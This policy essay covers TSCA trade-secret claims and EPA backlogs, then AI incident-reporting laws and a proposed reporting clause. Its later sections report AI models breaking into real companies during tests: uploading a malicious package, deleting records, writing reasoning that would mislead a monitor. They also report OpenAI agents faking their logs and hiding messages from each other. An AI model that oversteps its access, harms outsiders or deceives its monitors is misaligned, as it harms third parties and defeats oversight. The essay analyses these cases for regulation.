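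Early on, justifications were often missing. *No justification*, by Schwarz and Denison, describes what the Environmental Defense Fund received when it asked EPA for the public files on about 70 new chemicals. Twenty months after the law changed, only 19 of the 69 files examined contained a document justifying the company's confidentiality claims. Among the companies that did supply one, four had blacked out their reasons for hiding a safety data sheet, the standard document that tells users about a chemical's dangers. Eight others called the sheet "marketing and sales information", which is exempt from justification.

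The files also contained 78 health and safety studies, and companies had redacted 55 of them in whole or in part. They gave reasons that purported to cover these redactions for only six studies, which were spread across four files. In three of those files, the stated reason was to protect the chemical's name. In the fourth, the company had redacted the reason.

Schwarz and Denison concluded that EPA was not giving the claims even a cursory look. That may go too far, because EPA had to review only a quarter of the filings that claimed confidentiality for anything other than names, and it might have been late in reviewing others. The sample was also not random, since it consisted mostly of chemicals that EPA had found unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. But a blacked-out toxicity study in a public file is easy to spot, and EPA had let dozens through. Schwarz and Denison also suspected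 that matters were no worse than before 2016. For these files, the law's new requirements for companies had not yet changed what the public could read.

EPA's 2023 rule, which lets the agency put incomplete filings on hold, should reduce denials for missing paperwork, but the latest figures do not yet show an overall fall in denials. Between October 2024 and April 2025, EPA's totals grew by 464 decisions, including 196 full denials and 150 full approvals. Many of these may have been older cases.

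### The backlog

EPA's page lists 17,364 cases as still under review on 1 April 2025, but that figure is almost certainly wrong. EPA had reported 7,121 open cases six months earlier, and the total number of cases had since grown by only 1,948. Subtracting the finished cases from the total leaves about 7,500. An extra 1 typed in front of 7,364 would explain nearly all of the discrepancy.

Even 7,500 is a large number of open cases. If EPA had met its 90-day deadline every time, it would have had about 1,000 open at the rate cases were arriving. Some of the rest may not have been overdue, because many claims to keep names off the public Inventory had a separate deadline, which EPA had extended from February 2024 to February 2026. But the backlog was growing, because EPA closed about 1,440 cases in those six months, including those that needed no decision, and received about 500 more than it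 closed.

Some of the growth came from a 2024 reporting exercise in which manufacturers updated EPA on what they made and imported. EPA also had computer trouble. In 2024 it was due to send companies final decisions on the names of 520 chemicals but sent only 254. It later reported that it had fixed the fault.

Section 8(e) notices waited years for review partly because the Act set no deadline for EPA to review them. But a deadline alone is not enough to ensure timely review, since EPA built up a backlog of confidentiality claims despite having one.

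### The challenge to the 2023 rule

The Environmental Defense Fund and the American Chemistry Council both asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn parts of EPA's 2023 confidentiality rule. The court had ruled against EPA over reverse engineering in 2019, but this time it ruled mostly in EPA's favor, in an opinion by Edwards (2024).

According to Justia's summary of *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2024), the court upheld EPA's definition of a health and safety study, so EPA can keep treating a company's name and product codes as separate from the study. The court also ruled that a company does not have to renew and justify an earlier confidentiality claim when its chemical goes on sale.

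The American Chemistry Council won on a narrower point. Some customers know a chemical only by its accession number, a public code that EPA uses for a chemical with a confidential name. The rule had required these customers to claim the name as confidential when they reported to EPA, even though they did not know it. The court struck down this requirement, so a manufacturer is less likely to lose a secret through a customer's mistake.

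### Inhance's plastic containers

Inhance Technologies treats plastic containers with fluorine gas to strengthen them and stop pesticides and other chemicals from leaking out. In 2020 PEER found PFAS in pesticides that states spray to kill mosquitoes. EPA investigated and concluded that Inhance's process created PFAS in the plastic and that the PFAS then passed into the containers' contents.

PEER and CEH asked EPA for its documents on this in January 2023. PEER and CEH (2024) complained that EPA had released only some of them, many with the test data blacked out. Bloomberg Law's *Data on PFAS in Some Plastics Concealed by EPA, Lawsuit Alleges* (2024) reports that the groups wanted the concentrations of PFAS in the plastic, the laboratory methods and any data on health effects. According to PEER, EPA had also withheld details of the products that companies packaged in the containers.

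EPA then decided it could release some of the data after all, and Inhance sued to stop the release. Inhance Technologies (2025) called the test data highly confidential and pointed out that it had handed the data over during an enforcement case that another appeals court later found EPA had no authority to bring. Farella Braun + Martel's *Industrial Company Files Action Challenging EPA Disclosure of Confidential Business Information* reports Inhance's allegation that the groups' request was part of a wider publicity and litigation campaign against it. In November 2025, Inside TSCA's *Court Faces Complex Suit Over Inhance’s Bid To Preserve TSCA CBI Claim* reported that Inhance had asked the judge to rule without a trial. The case was still open in April 2026, more than three years after the groups made their request.

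The groups have a strong case for disclosing the measurements. The amount of PFAS in a container affects how much reaches the people who use its contents, and EPA counts studies of exposure as health and safety studies. A measurement of exposure does not become a trade secret because the enforcement case failed, though that failure may make EPA's demand for the data look unfair. Whether to disclose the list of packaged products is a harder question. The list could reveal Inhance's customers, whose identity the Act protects, but without it shoppers cannot tell which products to avoid.

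### Eighty-four unredacted notices

The Environmental Defense Fund and four other groups sued EPA in March 2020, alleging that for new chemicals it published notices late, kept incomplete public files and let companies hide health and safety studies. According to The Daily Climate's *EPA must increase transparency on chemical reviews, judge rules*, environmental groups won a ruling from a judge in Washington that EPA must release the non-confidential information about a new chemical within five days of receiving the application.

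The parties to the 2020 case, now called Environmental Defense Fund v. Zeldin, spent years arguing over whether the court's file should include companies' notices in full. In December 2025 the court ordered EPA to give the groups 84 unredacted notices by 23 March 2026. Keller and Heckman's *TSCA CBI Claims Face Heightened Litigation and Imminent Expiration Deadlines* (2026) puts the number at several hundred, but other accounts agree on 84.

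The order does not make the notices public. The groups' lawyers must file anything confidential under seal, discuss it only in closed hearings, and destroy or return it when the case ends. EPA began notifying the companies in January, and each had 30 days to go to court.

Arkema, the North American arm of a speciality chemicals group, sued EPA on 13 March. According to the law firm Steptoe, Arkema argues that the order covers too much, protects the information too weakly, and goes beyond what the Act allows. Four days later EPA asked the court to postpone the deadline, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Asks Court for Time to Address Arkema’s Trade Secret Concern* (2026). The court moved it first to 22 May and then to 24 July. Another law firm, Beveridge & Diamond, expected a further delay in its *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

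In *Keeping Secrets Under TSCA Has Never Been Easy*, Bergeson (2026) calls the order highly unusual. She objects that EPA negotiated the protective terms without the companies, most of which probably did not know the case concerned their notices. She also says the terms are weaker than EPA's own precautions and offer no commercially satisfactory remedy if someone accidentally leaks a secret.

Her complaint about the companies' absence is fair. EPA was defending its own conduct in the case and had less to lose from a leak than the companies did. But the groups allege that companies have blacked out information the Act makes public, and nobody can test that allegation without seeing the blacked-out information. A narrower order might have met both concerns by starting with the safety studies and the companies' written justifications, and leaving out recipes and production volumes unless they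 became relevant.

### The first claims expire

The ten-year limit first took effect on 22 June 2026. EPA published its first list of expiring claims on 23 April, the last day it could give the required 60 days' notice. Wiley Rein's *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026) counts 294 claims on the list, including some in section 8(e) notices. Steptoe reports that EPA expects the expiries to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027.

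Companies apply for extensions through an online form. They cannot use it to add new claims or revive ones that EPA has already denied.

EPA sets a single expiry date for each confidential chemical name, counted from the first claim it approved for that name after June 2016. Suppose a rival made a claim for K-40's name in July 2016 and EPA approved it. If K-40's maker filed its own claim in 2022, that claim would also expire in July 2026, after only four years.

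Companies complained about this work before it began. According to Steptoe, they worried about how EPA would notify them and how they would keep track of claims after staff had left. They wanted EPA to group claims by chemical instead of by filing, and to allow more time. EPA officials admitted they were "scrambling" to prepare the online system. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims* also lists mergers and lost passwords as problems. It notes that EPA's first list gave case numbers but no company names, so companies had to search their own records for matches. EPA later published lists of the companies concerned.

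The most serious of these concerns is that a company could lose a valuable secret because EPA's message went to someone who had retired. But companies had known about the limit for ten years, and EPA has provided some protection. In its slides for companies, *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), EPA promises to release nothing until it has given proper notice and finished any review it owes.

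That promise also means that EPA's delays harm the public. EPA must review every extension request, not just a sample, and is supposed to decide before the claim expires. For many claims from 2016, this will be the first real check, because they fell outside the original sample. EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration* advises companies to request an extension if they are unsure whether their information is exempt, so cautious companies will probably add to EPA's work by filing unnecessary requests. Meanwhile, according to Beveridge & Diamond, EPA's budget request for 2027 would cut about 61 full-time posts from its TSCA work.

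Claims had begun to expire by July, but as of early December EPA does not appear to have reported how many companies requested extensions, how many it granted or what it released, so it is not yet clear what has become public. When a claim expires, EPA no longer has to protect the information, but someone still has to prepare and post a fuller version of the document or ask for a copy. For an old section 8(e) notice, the fuller version might restore a chemical name that has been missing from the public copy for ten years.

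### Congress after the elections

Public debate over the two 2026 drafts to amend TSCA has been about testing, new chemicals and the review of existing ones, and confidentiality is not a main subject of either draft. The House draft could still change details of section 14, because Wiley Rein's *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026) describes it as revising many parts of the Act.

Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) notes that both drafts would limit EPA's ability to suspend its review of a new chemical. This might indirectly affect confidentiality. If the limits covered the short hold that EPA can place on filings with incomplete confidentiality claims, companies would have less reason to correct those filings quickly.

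Neither draft had been formally introduced by the summer, and Democrats had responded coolly to both. The fees that companies pay towards EPA's work under the Act were due to end on 30 September, and Congress also wanted to renew them. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that a temporary spending law signed on 2 September extended the fees without a wider agreement.

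In November the Democrats won control of both chambers of the Congress that begins in January 2027. Aidala thinks the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees but probably will not make more substantive changes to the Act (*The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

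## Writing a duty to report AI risks

AI developers already have to tell governments about some of the dangers they discover. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered new general-purpose models since August 2025, though the European Commission could not enforce those rules for another year, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

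### What the laws require

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

Each state requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's copy of the Californian statute, covers four kinds of event:

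- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

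A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

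| Law | What starts the duty | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA section 8(e) | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk | 30 days after obtaining it | EPA | $49,772 a day |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
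| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or having reason to believe so | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it happened | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
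| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident that the model caused or probably caused | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois terms come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The version used here is the Senate's text of the bill from before the governor signed it in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms which agency administers the signed Act and describes its definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to those of the other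 two states.

All three states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Their deadlines for other incidents differ mainly in when they start. A developer in New York or Illinois has 72 hours after it has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which may let a developer investigate for weeks before it accepts that it has discovered one. EPA closed this gap for chemicals by counting the time a company spends deciding toward the deadline.

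The European deadlines appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the part of the code that covers the most advanced models. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show that it complies with the Act, whose Article 101 sets the fines.

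The state penalties are small compared with TSCA's. TSCA's maximum penalty passes $1 million after three weeks without a report, although EPA usually settles for far less. A state fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company big enough to face it. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clauses cover only large ones.

### Incidents and information

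Section 8(e) applies as soon as a company has evidence of a substantial risk, whether or not the chemical has hurt anyone. The state AI laws require urgent reports only after an event, and three of the four kinds of event involve actual harm.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators narrowed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, partly by limiting certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

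Deception is the only trigger that doesn't require an injury, so reports of it could give a real warning. But the trigger excludes behavior in tests designed to elicit deception, where developers are most likely to see it. The exclusion has a good reason: researchers build such tests to make models fail, and requiring a legal report for every failure would burden the companies that test most thoroughly. But it also means that a developer can watch a model disable its monitoring in a well-designed test without having to report it urgently to the state.

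The state laws do require some information when nothing has gone wrong. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, though in California it can choose another reasonable schedule. Because these duties follow the calendar or the release date, a result that alarms staff in January might not reach the state until April.

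Developers must report much more under the European code. By the time a developer puts a model on the market, it must normally give the AI Office an unredacted report. The report must include all the evaluation results that bear on the model's most serious risks, an explanation of how the developer ran the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The developer must update the report if its reasons for considering the model safe enough no longer hold, for example because the model has gained new abilities or has nearly caused a serious incident. An alarming test result can therefore trigger a report to the AI Office even if no incident has occurred. But the code sets no fixed deadline for completing such an update, only "a reasonable amount of time".

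Vinyl chloride shows how much the choice of trigger can matter. Regulators could have learned of the danger more than a year earlier under a duty triggered by Maltoni's animal results than under one triggered by the deaths at Goodrich. Most of the state AI triggers come even later in the chain of events than the Goodrich deaths did. A report filed after a model has helped to kill 50 people is too late to warn anyone about that attack, though it may help investigators and prevent a second one.

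### A clause modelled on section 8(e)

A legislature that wanted the earlier warning could write something like this:

> 1. If a frontier developer obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that one of its models presents a substantial risk of serious harm to people or property, it shall report that information to the Agency within 15 days. It shall correct the report if later information materially changes it.
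> 2. The duty applies even if no harm has occurred and the developer has not released the model.
> 3. A risk is substantial if the severity and likelihood of the harm make it of considerable concern. If the information shows that a model can materially help to cause a catastrophe, the developer shall report it without weighing the likelihood.
> 4. A developer obtains information when an employee or contractor learns of it, or would have learned of it by promptly reviewing warnings from the developer's own monitoring.
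> 5. A developer need not report information that it knows the Agency has, or that only repeats a risk it has already reported for the same model. Information that significantly changes the estimated severity or likelihood of the harm, in either direction, does not count as repetition.

Paragraphs 1 and 3 closely follow the Act and EPA's guidance. The guidance treats cancer as serious enough to report almost regardless of exposure, and paragraph 3 treats catastrophes similarly. The 15-day deadline matches both SB 53's and the one EPA originally set for chemicals. Paragraph 5 is stricter than EPA's exemption for corroborative studies, under which Elementis could withhold a more informative cancer study.

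### Claude models in real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Each happened during a security test in which the model had to find secret information on a fictional target. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company, was connected to the internet by mistake.

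The AI model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

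SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report any of these incidents. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the acts that can make a risk catastrophic, but there is no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Someone could argue that the second trigger covers any harm from such a risk, however small, but that reading would make the definition's high threshold almost pointless.

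It is less clear whether the deception trigger applies. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. But Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic found that this reasoning would have convinced one of its newer automated monitors that no real harm was occurring. Studies of the model's internal workings weakly suggested that it was less sure the internet was a simulation than it wrote. California's attorney general might call that deception, but would also have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

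The European code fits these incidents better. It counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and covers a model's whole life, including development. A developer following the code would probably have had five days to report each incident after learning that its model was involved.

The model clause would also cover these incidents, because software that attacks real companies for hours, despite plentiful evidence that they are real, presents a substantial risk of serious harm to property even if the damage so far is modest. It is harder to decide when Anthropic obtained the information. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but nobody noticed it until August. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and missed it. After finding it, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which found nothing new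 of similar severity.

Paragraph 4 gives developers time for a prompt review. Starting the reporting deadline at every automated flag would have made no sense here, since nearly all the flags were false alarms. But if the deadline started only once an employee understood the problem, companies would benefit from not looking. Like section 8(e), paragraph 4 does not require anyone to search old records, so it would not have revealed the January incident sooner.

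The early disclosures also contained mistakes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described the three incidents the company then knew of. The company considered them closer to operational failures and thought Claude had believed its targets were part of the simulation. By September it had decided that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A company working to a deadline will sometimes get the cause wrong, which is why paragraph 1 requires corrections. SB 53 allows a developer to file an amended report but does not require it.

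OpenAI's case from the same summer comes closer to SB 53's definition. According to the news site Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that a "swarm" of OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for each other, faked parts of their own activity logs and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faking a log is deception that subverts monitoring, and the test appears to have been about hacking rather than deception. Even so, state lawmakers called it "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, said the incident would have fallen under SB 1047, his stricter earlier bill, which the governor vetoed. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

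### A dangerous ability with no incident

Suppose a developer tests a model and finds that people with no training in biology can use it to plan the production of a dangerous virus almost as well as specialists. Nobody has tried to make the virus, and the model has not left the company.

Under SB 53 this is not a critical safety incident, so the 15-day reporting duty doesn't apply. If the developer releases the model, it must publish a summary of its assessment by the time of release. If it keeps the model for its own staff, it must send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it could argue that misuse by outsiders doesn't count as such a risk. If it shelves the model, the state may never learn of the result, although someone could still steal the weights and a competitor may be about to release a similar model.

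The model clause would require a report within 15 days. The agency could then ask how well the company protects the weights and what safeguards it plans, and could alert the government's biosecurity specialists before the release. A duty modelled on section 8(e) adds most to the present laws in this case.

This case is also the most likely to produce too many reports. Frontier models improve steadily, and a cautious developer might report every increase in a biology score. The state laws already require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. To limit unnecessary reports, the agency could presume that a result is reportable if it crosses one of the developer's own thresholds. That would give companies something like the numerical cut-offs EPA uses for lethal doses. A developer might respond by setting its thresholds too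 high, so the general test in paragraph 1 would have to apply as well.

### A known weakness

Suppose the developer has told the agency that a certain kind of prompt gets its chatbot to ignore its safety training in 2 per cent of attempts. If a second team repeats the test on the same model and gets the same figure, neither SB 53 nor the model clause would require another report. If the second team instead found a method that worked in 40 per cent of attempts, the clause would require another report because the harm would be much more likely. SB 53 still would not require one unless someone used the method to cause a catastrophe.

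The clause would also require a report if the same weakness turned up in the developer's next model. Chemical regulators similarly treat a result in a new species as new information. A weakness that persists in the next model is probably harder to fix than one that doesn't.

Real cases will be harder to classify. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents a severe example of known problems. It had already described a model that rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business, and another that searched a computer for users' passwords and similar credentials. A company that wanted to stay silent could have argued that the break-ins only confirmed those findings, much as DuPont was ready to argue that its data on pregnant workers confirmed earlier results in animals. Paragraph 5 rules out this argument, because the incidents changed Anthropic's view of how severe these problems'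 consequences could be.

### The argument for copying the chemical duty

The case for such a clause rests on five claims:

1. Developers learn about serious risks before governments do.
2. Some of them will keep quiet unless the law makes them report.
3. Current laws do not bring the information to governments in time.
4. An agency that had the information could use it to prevent harm.
5. The benefits would exceed the costs, including the loss of any tests that developers stop running.

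Developers know more than governments about models they have not released, but their advantage is smaller once outsiders can use a model or suffer its effects. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. The victim of a cyberattack can sometimes find out within hours, whereas a worker exposed to a chemical may not fall ill until decades later.

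AI companies have a mixed record of disclosing risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their incidents. Anthropic did so nine days after OpenAI and urged other laboratories to search their own records. This is a much better record than that of the vinyl chloride makers. But voluntary disclosure reveals nothing about companies that choose not to disclose. California's legislature found that not all large developers report consistently enough, and KQED cites a warning from the Future of Life Institute that many are quietly retreating from their safety commitments. A duty to report would matter most for those companies.

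The third claim is true of the American state laws, which do not require bad test results to be reported urgently, but only partly true of Europe.

The fourth claim is the weakest. A section 8(e) notice goes to an agency that can order more tests and restrict the chemical. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services review incident reports and pass them to other officials, but it doesn't let the office order a test or stop a release. Copying section 8(e) without the rest of TSCA would give an agency warnings without the power to order tests or impose restrictions. Even so, the agency could warn likely victims and tell other developers what to look for. All four of Anthropic's incidents involved the same outside test builder, and a quick warning could have helped the builder's other customers, if it had any.

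### Fast-changing models and unsettled tests

A chemical stays the same for decades, so a rat study from 1981 was still relevant in 2001. A developer may replace an AI model within months and adjust it every few weeks, so the model that a report describes may no longer exist by the time an agency has read the report.

However, a weakness found in one model often persists in later ones. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The old result overstated the danger of the new models, but it identified a problem they still had. The speed at which models change is therefore a good reason for a short reporting deadline and for corrections, but it does little to justify having no duty to report.

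The lack of agreed tests is a more serious problem. Toxicologists have standard methods for measuring a lethal dose, and EPA can set numerical thresholds for the results. AI evaluations vary with the prompts, the tools the model can use and the testers' effort. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal how badly its models could behave, and the company says that building tests that predict behaviour in ordinary use is an open research problem. Its simulated exercise has the same limitation, because the newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

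An agency would therefore receive both false alarms and false reassurance. Section 8(e) allows for some error of this kind, since it requires reports before a risk is proven. But EPA's staff can judge a rat study by the standards of an established science, while an AI agency couldn't judge a result without the test method and examples of the output. The European code requires both, along with comparisons with human performance where relevant, and an American law could do the same.

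### Whether "substantial risk" is too vague

AI developers would have to interpret "substantial risk," a phrase that chemical companies have struggled to interpret since 1976, as the Compliance Audit Program showed. At first, developers would have no past decisions to learn from, and an unclear case might involve a model worth billions of dollars.

The present AI laws are hardly clearer. A developer must already decide whether deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the dispute over OpenAI's incident suggests that even legislators aren't sure what the law covers. Incidents seem easier to define than risks only because most of the definition depends on deaths and injuries, which are easy to recognise after they happen, when a report can no longer prevent them. Published examples and the developers' own thresholds would make a risk-based duty more predictable. The agency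 should write the examples before it starts imposing penalties, and revise them more often than EPA has.

### Whether developers would test less

A duty to report bad results gives companies a reason not to look for them, as it may have done with chemicals. AI developers are less free to stop testing, because they need evaluations to know whether a model works. State law also requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk and to follow that description. A company could weaken its plan, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days.

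A reporting duty is therefore unlikely to discourage required tests. It is more likely to discourage exploratory ones, including searches like the one that found the January incident, for which Anthropic voluntarily scanned 481 million transcripts. If each old incident it found had carried a penalty that grew by the day, its lawyers might have advised against the search. The law could protect developers that search voluntarily and report promptly, as EPA's audit policy does for companies, without protecting those that already knew about an incident. The European code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

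Business groups raised a different objection to SB 53. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and OpenAI wanted a single national policy. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but backed the bill because it did not want to wait for Washington. The objection has some force, since a developer may already have to report one incident to three states and the EU on different timetables. The state laws let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead, once there is one. A duty to report information would need to be national even more than a duty to report incidents, because a worrying test result would concern every state equally.

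### Who would read the reports, and who would notice a missing one

EPA left thousands of chemical notices waiting for years, and an AI agency could do the same. The three state laws improve on TSCA in one respect, by requiring the agency to review developers' incident reports, but none sets a deadline for the review. New York and Illinois will at least charge large developers for the cost of running the system.

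The number of reports should be manageable. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 developers. If 15 developers each filed as many reports as the average chemical company that files under section 8(e), an agency would receive about 240 a year, less than half of EPA's total. Each report would probably take longer to assess, though, and few people can assess them. The same experts urged the EU to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and raise salaries, and they worried that nobody there had time to follow developments in the field.

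Developers may withhold reports that they are required to send. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California's law for having no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. EPA learned in roughly the same ways of the studies that DuPont and Elementis had withheld. Violations would be harder to detect under the model clause, because a test result leaves no trace outside the developer's own files, whereas a company that has been hacked may complain.

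SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. These employees are the most likely to know about an alarming evaluation, but late amendments removed protection for contractors, even though outside contractors also build and run tests.

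Illinois adds independent audits from 2028. In the Senate's text, the auditor can see unredacted documents but has to check only the section on safety plans and risk assessments, not the next section, which contains the duty to report incidents. A legislature that adopted the model clause could extend the audit to cover it, so that an outside auditor would compare the company's test results with the reports it had filed.

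## Limiting trade-secret claims over AI evaluations

Developers with a duty to report must give test results to a government agency, but customers, independent researchers and rival developers mostly see only what a developer publishes. California, New York and Illinois all let the developer decide what to leave out.

### What developers may redact

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact parts of its published safety documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed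 contain almost the same clause.

| | TSCA section 14 | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for secrecy | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other laws |
| Justification | For most claims, written answers to EPA's questions, which a company official certifies | A short explanation in the published document |
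| Review | EPA reviews all claims for the names of chemicals on sale, and a sample of the others | No official has a duty to review redactions |
| Expiry | Ten years for most claims, renewable | None |
| Information that must stay public | Most of any health and safety study of a chemical on sale | None |

One advantage of the AI laws is that readers see the developer's reason for a redaction next to the redacted text. Under TSCA, companies send their explanation to EPA, and some have blacked out parts of it in the public file.

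An attorney general could probably challenge an unnecessary redaction, because a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" risks a fine. But someone first has to suspect that the redaction is unnecessary, which is hard to tell from a blacked-out paragraph. The redaction also never expires, but the developer may delete the original after five years, and then nobody can restore the text.

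The first version of New York's law required developers to make unredacted safety plans available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also required them to keep records of specific tests and their results, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. The amended law's rules on publication and redaction contain neither requirement.

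The audits that Illinois will require offer a partial check. California and New York lack this check, as the law firm Akerman notes. The developer can require the auditor to read the unredacted documents on the developer's premises without taking notes. Because the audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains the redaction clause, the auditor should check whether the redactions were necessary. However, the developer may redact the auditor's report before sending it to the state, so it could black out any criticism of its redactions.

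Reports that developers send to the states are even more secret. All three laws exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from public records requests, so developers don't have to claim confidentiality for them. California's legislature said that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The public will get an annual summary of incidents with the developers' names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

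### Results given to the federal government

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to an October article in Lawfare. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which test results developers hand over or what officials have promised to keep secret.

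A journalist could request the results under the Freedom of Information Act, but would probably not get them, because the Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. Courts used to ask whether releasing the information was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer that submits unpublished evaluations under such an assurance would meet both conditions without having to show that disclosure would hurt it.

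Section 14 gives companies less protection, because they must still certify likely competitive harm, and most of a safety study is public anyway.

The results of tests that the government runs itself may be easier to obtain. The exemption for commercial information covers only what an agency obtains from someone outside the federal government, so the government's own findings might not qualify unless they revealed a developer's secrets. But the government could withhold them under other exemptions, such as the one for classified information.

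### An AI counterpart of the health and safety study

TSCA can open safety studies to the public because it defines them. The state AI laws have no equivalent term, so a developer may treat a test of its model's ability to help make weapons much like any other business document. A legislature could use a definition like this:

> A safety evaluation is any test or study of what an AI model can do or tends to do that bears on a risk of serious harm to people or property. It includes the information the results depend on. This definition applies regardless of who carried out the evaluation or whether the results are reassuring.

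The second sentence follows EPA's reading of "underlying" information. The results of an AI test depend on the version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, which tools it could use, how many attempts it had and how the testers graded its answers. A developer could withhold the price of the test and the names of the staff who ran it, because those details don't affect the results.

Ordinary product tests are harder to classify. A developer may use the same programming test to advertise its model and to judge whether the model could carry out a cyberattack. The test should count as a safety evaluation if the developer relied on it in a risk assessment, or if the result would change a reasonable person's view of the risk. Otherwise, a developer could keep an unfavorable result secret by having its marketing department run the test.

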